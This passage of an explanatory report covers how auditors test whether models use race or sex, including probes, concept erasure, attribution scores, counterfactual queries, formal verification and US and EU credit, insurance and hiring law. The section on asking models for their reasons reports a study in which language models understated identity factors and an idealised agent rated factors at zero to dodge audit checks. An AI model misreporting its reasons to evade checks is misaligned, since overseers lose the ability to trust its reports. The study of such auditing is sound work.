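Researchers often test for a concept by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activations. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues, trained a network only to detect disease in chest X-rays. They then froze it, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race, which it did with an AUC of 0.86. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a probe on a chest X-ray model predicted patients' demographic attributes better than experienced radiologists did from the same images.

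A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. The network uses information only if changing or removing it changes the output. Suppose a layer contains one number for the severity of a disease and another for sex, and the output is the first number. A probe can recover sex perfectly, but changing the second number would not affect the output.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed that a probe can assign importance to a concept the network never learned to rely on. They trained a skin-cancer network on images without any microscope lens, so it couldn't have learned to rely on one. They then inserted a lens into some of the test images, more often for melanomas than for other conditions. As the lens became a better sign of melanoma in the test images, the probe's importance score for it rose to as much as 12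 percent of the total over all concepts. The network was the same throughout, so the score was measuring the association between the lens and melanoma in the test data.

Their alternative, ICON, analyzes all the concepts together. It calculates the share of a layer's variation that each concept explains, given the others and the correct answer, and the share that remains unexplained. Under ICON, the lens scored below 1 percent in the last two layers of the clean network. In networks trained to use the lens, its score rose with the degree of reliance.

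ICON also found an unplanned shortcut. A network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans was right 60 percent of the time, and sex explained more of its output than any other concept. Rane and colleagues retrained it on a sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, and accuracy fell to 53 percent, close to chance. (The sample was also smaller, which may account for part of the drop.)

Low ICON scores are weaker evidence. When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the one that contributes more. This prevents false alarms, but it can hide a forbidden concept that is closely related to a legitimate one. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, three concepts scored between 0.001 and 0.004, yet a separate statistical test found that the output depended on them. About 22 percent of the variation in the output remained unexplained, either because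 a relevant concept was missing from the list or because the network represents some concepts in ways a linear method can't capture. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's findings with targeted tests.

Detectors can also disagree about whether information is present. *SHORTKIT-ML* applied 13 of them to chest X-ray models, comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. Three flagged everything. Of the other ten, an average of 3.6 flagged sex and 3.3 flagged race on one dataset.

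### Erasing a concept

If use means that removing the information changes the output, the obvious test is to remove it. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for doing so with the smallest possible change to the activations. For a yes/no concept whose value *z* is known for each case, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − (μ₁ − μ₀)(z − p),

where *h* stands for the activations, μ₁ and μ₀ for their averages in the two groups, and *p* for the proportion of cases with *z* = 1. The edit moves each group's average to the overall average, and no linear classifier can then predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess. A second version doesn't need to know *z* for each new case. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it removes at most one direction from the activations when the concept has two values.

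One direction may not be enough. Suppose one activation has these values, and the four kinds of patient are equally common:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | +1 | −1 |
| Healthy | −1 | +1 |

The average is zero for both sexes, so the formula changes nothing. But anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out the patient's sex, and so can a later layer that has a number for the diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasing a concept over all cases from the stricter requirement of erasing it within each category of the task, which this example fails.

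Real networks retain a lot of information about a concept after linear erasure. In the chest X-ray study by Kim, Kim and colleagues, removing race, like removing sex, barely affected diagnosis. A probe predicted race with an AUC of 0.83, and removing race in the same way as sex lowered diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. But a small neural network could recover race from the remaining activations with an AUC of 0.91. Kim, Kim and colleagues also tried nonlinear erasure on five attributes. Sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a fifth as large as that of heart failure, but not zero.

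These figures are reassuring, but Kim, Kim and colleagues retrained the diagnostic classifier after each removal. If the original classifier had used race, the new one could have switched to something else that works equally well, and accuracy would have stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that accurate diagnosis hardly requires the linear part of race, but not whether a given classifier uses it, which is the auditor's question. Accuracy can also remain stable while the outputs for many individual patients change.

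Erasure can also make a network appear to use a concept that it doesn't use. In the layer with one number for severity and one for sex, suppose women have more severe disease on average. Erasing sex then changes the severity number as well, so the output changes even though the network doesn't use the number for sex. In the chest X-ray study, the strength of the statistical link between an attribute and a finding explained about half of the variation in how much accuracy fell after erasure. We would expect this if removing an attribute also removed legitimate signs of disease.

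Removing race also barely narrowed the accuracy gap between racial groups. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 afterwards. Kim, Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the groups in how common the findings are and how they appear on X-rays. Unequal accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model uses race, and a model may still serve some groups worse than others after race has been successfully erased.

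An auditor with access to the network can run a better test by keeping everything after the edited layer fixed and comparing the outputs case by case. If no output changes, the erased component played no role in those cases. Concluding that the network did not use race requires assuming that the erased component contained all the information about race that the later layers could use. An AUC of 0.91 after linear erasure shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. If the outputs do change, the network uses the erased component, but possibly for something other than race.

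### Words and features in language models

Words look more promising than pixels because a name or a pronoun has a meaning of its own. Suppose a résumé-screening model lowers its rating by 1 if a résumé contains a woman's name, the phrase "women's chess club", or both. If a résumé contains both, deleting either one leaves the rating unchanged, so a test that deletes one at a time would find no effect. Attribution has an advantage here because it also covers the case where both are missing. Baseline Shapley, with both absent in the baseline, gives each a score of −½.

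The nonzero scores prove that the model depends on the name and the phrase. To conclude that the model doesn't use *sex*, an auditor would need to list everything in a résumé that can reveal it, including hobbies, career breaks and writing style, and show that the model depends on none of these features. Many of them, like the proxies in a table, also carry legitimate information about the candidate.

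Attribution also works on a network's activations, and the paper by Lundstrom and colleagues extends integrated gradients to them. But activations don't come with a fixed list of features. In the earlier layer with severity *s* and sex *g*, the output is *s*. For a patient with *s* = 1 and *g* = 1, and a baseline of zero for both, severity scores 1 and sex scores 0. The same layer can also be described by *g* and the sum *u* = *s* + *g*. The output is then *u* − *g*, so the sum scores 2 and sex scores −1. Both calculations are correct. The score for sex depends on which other features are listed, because changing *g* while *u* stays fixed means changing severity in the opposite direction. A zero for an internal feature therefore means little unless there are independent grounds for that choice of features.

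Changing the activations gives more direct evidence. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with language models that screen job candidates. When they added realistic details to the instructions, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or a rule to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups. They then used a simple artificial dataset to find directions in the activations correlated with race and gender, and neutralised those directions at run time. This reduced the differences to below 2.5 percent in every case, and typically to below 1 percent, while the models largely kept their performance.

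Editing the directions reduced the bias, which is good evidence that they had contributed to it but not that the edited models no longer use race or gender. A small average difference can hide many individual decisions that depend on a name, as the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues showed, and other directions may contain some of the same information. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which outside auditors of a commercial model often lack.

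### Asking the model for its reasons

An auditor can ask a language model what influenced its answer. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such self-reports from five models. Each model answered a question and then rated the importance of every listed factor from 0 to 1. The study replaced or removed one factor at a time, three times each, and recorded how often the answer changed.

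On questions designed to reveal social bias, the models often rated identity factors such as race and gender as less important than these tests indicated. In one example, Helen and John interview for an engineering job. Helen does badly on the mathematics questions, while John does well and gets the job. Asked who is good at mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John. The table compares its ratings with the test results.

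| Factor | Importance according to the model | Share of edits that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (gender) | 0.0 | 1 |
| Behaviour | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 1 |
| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model hiding the influence of gender. But their edit swaps the two people's identities. If Helen and John change places, Helen becomes the one who did well, so the correct answer changes. An unbiased reader would therefore also "depend on gender" in this test. A better test would change both candidates' genders while keeping the story clear, for example by replacing Helen with Henry and John with Joan, and check whether the model still picks the person who did well.

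The zero for behaviour is also odd, because swapping who did well should produce the same story as swapping the names, yet only swapping the names changed the answer. Perhaps the automatic edit did not alter the text as intended. The example shows that a model's stated reasons can disagree with a test of its behaviour, but it is weak evidence of gender bias.

The paper's main argument is about which statements an auditor checks. If the auditor saves time by checking only the factors that the model rates as important, a factor rated zero is never checked. Zhang and colleagues calculated what an ideal score-maximising agent would do under this rule, given that every check carries some risk of a penalty from random error. The agent rated 36.9 percent of the factors at zero to avoid checks on them. When the auditor reserved 10 percent of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings,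 about 98 percent of the agent's ratings were truthful. Real language models behaved similarly when the researchers showed them the rewards for each option, but much less so when the models had to work out the best strategy themselves.

Auditors should test a forbidden concept however the model rates its influence. If the model's output states that race influenced an answer, the auditor has a lead that a controlled edit can confirm. A denial doesn't rule out that influence, because a model that is mistaken about itself or has an incentive to leave race out would produce the same denial.

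Some researchers hope to bypass such statements by translating activations directly into text. Anthropic describes one such method, natural language autoencoders, in which its model Claude learns to turn its own internal states into readable sentences. According to Anthropic, techniques that describe a model's inner workings in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. Easier detection doesn't mean these techniques can rule such problems out. If a translation mentions a patient's race, the auditor has something to investigate. An omission is evidence that the model isn't using race only to the extent that someone has measured how often the tool leaves out race when a model is known to be using it.

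## How are attributions used as evidence in lending, insurance and hiring?

Lenders use attribution scores mainly to choose the reasons they give applicants they refuse. Some analysts also offer a low score as evidence that a model makes little use of race or sex. None of the laws described below requires attribution scores for either purpose. These laws concern why a company refused someone, whether it treated people differently because of a protected attribute, and whether its decisions disadvantaged a group.

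### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason, even if no one intended to discriminate.

Disparate treatment and disparate impact can each occur without the other. The earlier lender that ignores group membership, but approves 20 of 100 members and 80 of 100 non-members, may face a claim of disparate impact. The two-input lending model is a case of disparate treatment even when it approves both groups at the same rate.

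The table matches three claims a lender might make to the meanings of non-use.

| The lender's claim | Closest meaning of non-use | What scores can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| We do not base decisions on the attribute itself | No dependence | An exact nonzero interventional score refutes it |
| We do not use a neutral input as a deliberate stand-in | No internal role, plus a claim about intent | They can show reliance on the input, but not why the lender chose it |
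| Our decisions do not disadvantage the group without good reason | No information in the decisions | They can help locate the source of a gap, but not justify it |

The match in the last row is only approximate, because decisions can carry information about a group without harming that group, and a lender may be able to justify a gap in approval rates.

### US credit rules after the 2026 change

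The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance or have exercised certain consumer rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and amended them in April 2026.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lets a statistical scoring system use age if it does not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant. The system may not use any other prohibited attribute as a variable, so a small attribution score for race is no defence. Agarwal and colleagues preferred a mortgage model in which race made up only 4 percent of the total score, but a lender could not lawfully use that model because race was one of its inputs.

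Whether age gets a negative attribution can depend on the baseline. Regulation B treats the value assigned to an older applicant's age as negative if, among other things, it is less favourable than the value for the most favoured younger age group. In the earlier model that rates people on age alone, a 70-year-old's attribution for age is zero with a 20-year-old as the baseline, but −1 with a 45-year-old, who gets the highest rating. The regulation requires the comparison with the 45-year-old.

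The 2026 amendment also removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which had recognised it as the "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. That test could make a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect unlawful unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. Under the new rule, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied intending to favour or disfavour a group.

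Attribution scores can't establish that intention. As the earlier zip code example showed, a model that learned from discriminatory decisions to use a proxy can have the same scores as one that uses it for a legitimate reason. Even the lender using the first model may have had no such intention, since training can give weight to a proxy without anyone asking for it.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received on the proposed rule opposed it, and several raised a similar objection, warning that intent is especially hard to prove for AI models. The CFPB replied that lenders still may not use neutral policies as proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that disparate-impact liability could hold back AI models that expand access to credit. This reply doesn't cover proxies that nobody intended, a consequence the CFPB accepted as Congress's choice.

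The courts may disagree. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held that it does, with little discussion, and two have assumed so without deciding. In October 2026, two organisations sued to overturn the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

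The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Such claims remain possible under federal housing and employment law, and California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict state rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Mortgage lenders, and other lenders in those states, therefore still have reason to test their models' effects.

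### Reasons for a refusal

US law also requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Asurity's *Credit Algorithms, Disparate Impact, and The Search For Less Discriminatory Alternatives* explains that in 2022 the CFPB issued guidance that this duty applies equally to decisions based on complex algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault highlights that, under the guidance, a lender could not excuse itself by arguing that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB withdrew the guidance on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

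Attribution scores are a natural way to choose the reasons, because they rank inputs by how far each one lowered the output. The official commentary on Regulation B describes a similar procedure for traditional scorecards, which add up points for each factor. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark or for all applicants.

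For a scorecard without interactions, this shortfall equals the interventional SHAP score when the comparison group is used as background data. The commentary therefore accepts two backgrounds, which can lead to different reasons when the model has interactions.

The two-input lending model shows how much the reasons can differ. The group member with a long credit file is refused because they score 0.5 and the passing mark is 0.6. Suppose all four kinds of applicant are equally common.

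| Background data | Score of membership | Score of file length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants exactly at the passing mark | 0 | −0.1 | Long credit file |
| All applicants | −0.05 | 0 | Group membership |

The only applicants exactly at the passing mark are members with short files, so the first comparison can't reveal an effect of membership. The lender would cite the long credit file as the only reason for denial, although the applicant would have got the loan as a non-member. The commentary's methods were sensible for scorecards that add up points, but for a model with interactions they can produce a list of reasons that omits the protected attribute even when it determined the outcome.

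A list of reasons also leaves out inputs with smaller scores. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so an input that ranks fifth may never appear. If thousands of refusal letters never mention sex, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Attribution charts may also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value in an interface modelled on professional risk tools. The interface showed scores as a bar chart and turned them into written reasons. Across 3,735 reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, no version made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently raised confidence. The participants were judging risk, not discrimination, but an auditor who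 sees a bar of length zero next to "sex" could easily gain the same unwarranted confidence.

### The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending practices, including its use of AI models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), listed these allegations among others:

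- One model used the average default rate of loans linked to an applicant's college or university. This made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be refused or get worse terms.
- A "knockout rule" automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.
- Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact, and trained them on arbitrary human decisions.
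- Its refusal notices were inaccurate, so applicants could not understand their own creditworthiness.

Earnest denied the allegations, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), and a settlement doesn't establish that they were true. None of the allegations in the announcement rests on attribution scores, but the case is useful for examining what scores could have contributed.

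A score for race would not have helped with the first allegation, which concerned a permitted input with unequal effects.

Scores for the other inputs could have helped to explain those effects. By completeness, each applicant's scores add up to the output minus a constant. If both groups' scores use the same background data, the constant cancels when we compare averages:

gap between the groups' average outputs = sum over all inputs of the gap between their average scores.

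Suppose the model's average output is 0.50 for Black applicants and 0.60 for White applicants. If the default rate of the applicant's school has an average attribution score of −0.05 for Black applicants and +0.03 for White applicants, it accounts for 0.08 of the 0.10 gap. This gives investigators a good reason to examine that variable, but removing it may not reduce the gap by 0.08, because a retrained model may rely more on other inputs. The comparison requires data on applicants' race, even if the model never receives that data.

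If a lender uses a knockout rule to reject people before its model scores them, even carefully computed attribution scores for the model can't reveal the rule. An auditor has to examine the whole decision process, and in this case reading the rule would be enough.

The settlement required Earnest to stop using both the school variable and the immigration rule. It also required annual disparate-impact tests, an inventory of models, and interpretable models for refusal notices (Metrey, 2025, *No AI Law?*). The tests address the models' effects and the interpretable models address the reasons given to applicants; neither requirement depends on race having an attribution score of zero.

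### Insurance and hiring rules

Colorado passed a law in 2021 to stop insurers from using outside consumer data and predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate. It covers data that correlate with a protected attribute and lead to disproportionately negative outcomes, beyond what the data's relationship to insurance losses and costs justifies. An insurer can therefore violate the law by using a proxy, even if its model never receives the protected attribute.

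In 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a test for life insurers. The insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates after accounting for permitted factors such as age and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points would lead to further tests. Because this method measures information about race in the decisions themselves, it can detect a proxy's effect even when an attribution score for race would miss it. It doesn't test whether changing race alone would change a decision.

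New York City uses a simpler comparison for hiring. Employers who use certain automated hiring tools must get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, who compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate. For the two lenders at the start of this section, the same calculation would give a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the one that ignores membership and 1 for the one that reverses its decision whenever membership changes. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't prove that a hiring tool ignores group membership.

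### Explanations under European law

EU data protection law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough.

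The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the two-input model, such an explanation could show the refused applicant that a non-member would have got the loan, a fact that an attribution score of zero would not show. But it would do so only if the company included membership among the data it varied.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in credit scoring, recruitment, and life and health insurance. Suppliers must give the businesses using these systems enough information to interpret the output. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act originally set these provisions to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main high-risk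 duties for these uses to December 2027 at the latest.

An explanation of this kind helps a person understand or challenge one decision. A company could satisfy the duty in every case without giving an auditor evidence that its model never uses a protected attribute.

### Who should compute the scores

The company under audit usually controls the model and chooses the background data, the encoding and the cases to explain. It also has an interest in the result, because a lender can cite a score of zero for race as evidence of compliance, while reporting a nonzero score may mean admitting a violation. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes research showing that whoever controls a model can keep its use of forbidden information from showing up in its attributions.

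Selective reporting can mislead an auditor even if every calculation is correct. In an earlier example, a random sample of 100 background cases had a 37 percent chance of giving the refused applicant a score of exactly zero for membership. A company that draws five such samples has a 90 percent chance of getting at least one zero (1 − 0.63⁵). If it reports only that run, the auditor sees a correct score from a genuinely random sample and has no sign that other runs gave nonzero scores.

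The choice of data can also hide a problem that begins before anyone applies. Hansen and Loftus warn that an auditor who doesn't know how a company selected its data may miss unfairness. In their hiring simulation, 63 percent of job seekers in one gender group applied, but only 23 percent in the other. If a company supplies only its applicants' records, the auditor's data won't be representative of the people looking for work. Age also raised the chance of an interview for one gender and lowered it for the other, so an average over both could understate its effect.

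An auditor should therefore give more weight to a company's nonzero score for a forbidden input than to a zero. The company had no reason to invent a nonzero score, and an exact interventional score that is nonzero proves that the model depends on the input. The company wanted a zero, so that result deserves little weight unless the auditor controlled the choices behind it.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed after training can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because observational data can't settle the question without causal assumptions. Their argument is persuasive for claims about intent or about how race has shaped applicants' circumstances. It is too strong for the narrower claim that a model doesn't depend on an input, because an auditor who can query the model isn't limited to observational data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that attributions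 of exactly zero at every point of the extended support establish this narrower claim.

The auditor, or someone else independent of the company, should therefore compute the scores. They need access to the whole decision process, including any rules that run before or after the model, and to the original records rather than a processed version. The auditor should choose the cases, background data, encoding and random seeds before seeing any results, and report every run. Re-running a sample of past applications and comparing the outputs with the company's logs can help confirm that the model under test is the one that made the decisions.

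Companies may object that such access would expose trade secrets or customers' data. To address this, a company could run the auditor's code on its own computers under supervision. The Court of Justice took a similar approach in C-203/22, ruling that a company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

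## Which other tests can support the claim that an input is not used?

An auditor who can query a model can test for dependence directly by changing the forbidden input and comparing the outputs. Other tests involve inspecting the model's structure, proving that an output cannot change, or looking for information about the attribute in the outputs. These tests support different claims of non-use, and no single test supports all four claims.

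### Changing only the forbidden input

For the refused applicant in the two-input lending model, one extra query is enough to show that the model uses *a*. When the auditor resubmits the application with *a* = 0 instead of 1, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

Suppose an auditor does this for 1,000 randomly drawn applicants and no output changes. If a share *q* of the population would get a different output, the chance of seeing no change is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *q* is 0.299 percent:

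(1 − 0.00299)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of that population would get a different output. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of applicants tested. If one of the 1,000 outputs changes, the model uses the input, and the upper limit on the share of people affected rises to about 0.47 percent.

The test requires two model outputs per applicant, or 2,000 in all. Bilodeau and colleagues computed SHAP scores in experiments on tabular data using 100 background samples and 500 groups of inputs, or about 50,000 outputs for each case. Faster algorithms exist for decision trees, but SHAP scores would not provide the 0.3 percent guarantee however quickly they were computed.

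The guarantee covers only the population from which the auditor drew the applicants. In a population of a million, 0.3 percent is still 3,000 people, and lowering the limit to one person in a million would take about 3 million applicants. The auditor should compare scores as well as decisions, because an applicant whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.7 still gets the loan. If a model's answers vary at random, as a language model's often do, the auditor has to repeat each query to separate the effect of the input from noise.

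*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often changing a protected input flips the decisions of small neural networks trained on public data. It tested the networks on real records and on 100,000 random combinations of input values. The table gives some of the results.

| What the network predicts | Protected input | Flips among real records | Flips among random combinations |
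|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 2.74% | 0.65% |
| Income | Race | 4.15% | 0.53% |
| Reoffending | Race | 8.77% | 2.73% |
| Reoffending | Age | 44.86% | 10.94% |
| Credit risk | Sex | 2.60% | 7.43% |
| Response to bank marketing | Age | 1.12% | 6.67% |

The last row has the lowest rate for real records of all nine combinations tested. Even at that rate, a random sample of 1,000 records would miss the dependence only about once in 80,000 attempts. The two columns differ by up to a factor of eight, and either can be the higher one, so a rate from random combinations is a poor substitute for one from real applicants.

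An auditor can search deliberately for rarer cases. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, a tool that joins two copies of a network and gives them the same permitted inputs but different protected ones. It uses the network's internal conditions to look for a pair of inputs that produces different decisions. Any such pair proves that the network's decisions depend on the protected inputs. But if the tool stops without finding one, the auditor has no figure like 0.3 percent to report, unless the search covered every possibility.

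### Inputs with many values

A yes/no input has only one alternative value, but an applicant's income could take thousands. Theorem 5.1 of Bilodeau and colleagues gives a guarantee for trying values at random. Take the applicant's current output as zero, and suppose the auditor wants to know whether the output reaches at least ε when the input rises by up to δ. The theorem assumes that the output never changes by more than *L* per unit of input. If the auditor makes *n* random queries and reports use whenever an output is above zero, then

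specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

An output that reaches ε takes a distance of at least ε/*L* to fall back to zero, so it is above zero on a stretch of length 2ε/*L* around the peak. Each query has a 2ε/(*L*δ) chance of landing on that stretch. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that chance is 40 percent, and five queries have a 92 percent chance of finding the change.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when several inputs change together, such as ten pixels that contain a watermark. Each query then has a 0.4¹⁰ chance of success, or about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent sensitivity requires roughly 20,000 queries, and the formula gives about 22,000.

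The proof doesn't account for peaks at the edge of the tested range, where half of the stretch lies outside the range. For one input, this halves the chance per query to 20 percent, so 90 percent sensitivity takes 11 queries instead of 5. For ten inputs with a peak in the corner, the chance falls to 0.2¹⁰, and the auditor needs about 22 million queries. The figure of 20,000 is therefore right for peaks well inside the range but isn't a worst-case guarantee.

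For a single input, evenly spaced values work better than random ones. In the example, testing three of them covers the whole range and is certain to detect any such change.

All these figures depend on *L*, which an auditor can't learn from outputs alone. A model that penalises only a narrow range of incomes would pass if every query fell outside that range. Decision trees have no finite *L*, because their outputs jump. But an auditor who can read a tree's thresholds for an input can test one value below the lowest threshold, one above the highest and one between each neighbouring pair. Those values produce every output the applicant could get by changing that input.

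### A comparison in hiring

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) compared the size of attributions with the effect of changing the inputs. A logistic regression trained on US census data predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for a tool that decides which candidates advance. Its inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40. Barach set all three to fixed baseline values for each person and ran the model again, which changed 8.0 percent of the decisions. The table shows how well four measures picked out those decisions.

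| Measure | AUC |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the decision threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected inputs' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |

An AUC of 0.265 is worse than guessing, so the decisions that changed tended to have a smaller protected share than those that did not. Barach's explanation is that the share does not reflect how close a candidate is to the threshold. Protected inputs can make up most of the attribution for a candidate who would be rejected anyway, while a small contribution from them can decide the outcome for a candidate close to the threshold.

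This result is stronger evidence against the ratio than against attribution in general. In a linear model with the same baseline, the sum of the protected inputs' SHAP scores equals the change in score, which was the best of the four measures. The comparison also favours the change in score, because the same re-scoring determines which decisions count as changed. An auditor who has both decisions can check directly whether they differ.

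Changing three inputs at once can also hide the use of an input, because two changes with opposite effects can cancel out. Only 0.90 percent of the decisions went from rejection to acceptance, and about 7.1 percent went the other way. Barach describes the baseline as the advantaged group's values, but in a logistic regression, giving someone the favoured value of every input cannot turn an acceptance into a rejection. At least one baseline value was therefore not the favoured one, so the changes could have cancelled out in some cases. Auditors should also change each protected input separately.

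### Leaving the input out

If a model never receives an input, its output can't depend on it. An auditor can certify that the input is absent without querying the model, by checking the list of inputs, the code that prepares them and the version in use. The output also can't depend on an input if the model is a decision tree that never splits on it or a linear formula in which the input's coefficient is zero.

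Sometimes an input does not appear in a trained model even though nobody planned to exclude it, which proves that the model does not use that input. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, trained 40 models on census data with 14 inputs, each model a sum of 10 to 100 trees. In 51 of the 560 combinations of model and input, the input did not appear in the model. These cases occurred in the smaller models.

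A tree model that never splits on an input doesn't use it, but one that does split on it may still not depend on it. For example, if one tree adds 0.1 for group members and another subtracts 0.1, their sum ignores membership. A nonzero exact interventional score proves that the model uses the input, but a score of zero is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

A developer can also keep the input and train the model to ignore it. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start from a network whose decisions provably don't depend on the protected input, such as one that gives everyone the same answer. They then update it using a method they prove preserves this property. The method uses randomised response, a survey technique that randomly records either a person's true answer or a random one. For a lender who only needs this guarantee, deleting the input's column is simpler.

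None of these methods deals with proxies. The lender who ignores membership and approves 80 non-members and 20 members would pass these tests. In Barach's hiring example, the model selected women at 0.078 times the rate of men. Reversing every decision that changed in the test raised the ratio to 0.449, still far from equality. Barach attributes the remaining gap to permitted inputs, such as education and working hours, that are correlated with the protected ones.

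### Proving that a decision cannot change

When a model does receive the input, a verifier can try to prove that changing it never changes the decision. *FairQuant* (2024) presents a tool that does this for neural networks. The tool takes a region of possible applicants and computes the range of outputs for each of the protected input's two values. If both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, changing the protected input can't change any decision in the region. If they lie on opposite sides, changing it changes every decision there. Otherwise, the tool splits the region and repeats the check on each part.

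In the two-input lending model, outputs range from 0.4 to 0.7 for non-members and from 0.5 to 0.6 for members. Both ranges contain refusals and approvals, so the first attempt is inconclusive. Splitting by file length shows that membership does change the decision. For short files, the output is 0.4 for non-members and 0.6 for members, and for long files it is 0.7 for non-members and 0.5 for members.

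The experiments in *FairQuant* covered 32 networks with 6 to 20 inputs and up to 10,000 hidden neurons. The tool found flipped decisions in all 32, so it could not certify any network as a whole, but it did certify between 19 and 99.8 percent of the possible inputs, depending on the network. For seven networks that predict reoffending from six inputs, it classified every possible input. Race could not change the decision for 97 to 98 percent of these inputs and did change it for the rest. Analyzing the largest network took 101 seconds. The percentages count all input combinations equally, however rare they are among real people.

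An undecided result from a verifier is not even weak evidence that an input is not used. Zhang and Sun cite earlier work by Biswas and Rajan in which a verifier showed that 19 of 25 networks depended on the tested input, left 6 undecided and verified none as independent of it. *FairQuant* tested the same 25 networks, among others, with a newer tool and found flipped decisions in all 25, including the 6 that had been undecided.

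Verification is also difficult for collections of decision trees. Naik and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that even deciding whether one pair of differing outputs exists is NP-hard, so every known method can take impractically long in the worst case. Their tool estimates how many regions of the input space are affected. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, it solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, on models with up to 100 trees and six levels. It solved fewer than half of those with more than 400 thresholds.

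At the settings used, a count of zero from this tool would not certify that the model makes no use of the input. For most datasets, the tool counted only changes of more than 2 in the model's raw output as the input crossed a single threshold. Three successive changes of 1.5 would add up to 4.5, but the count would still be zero.

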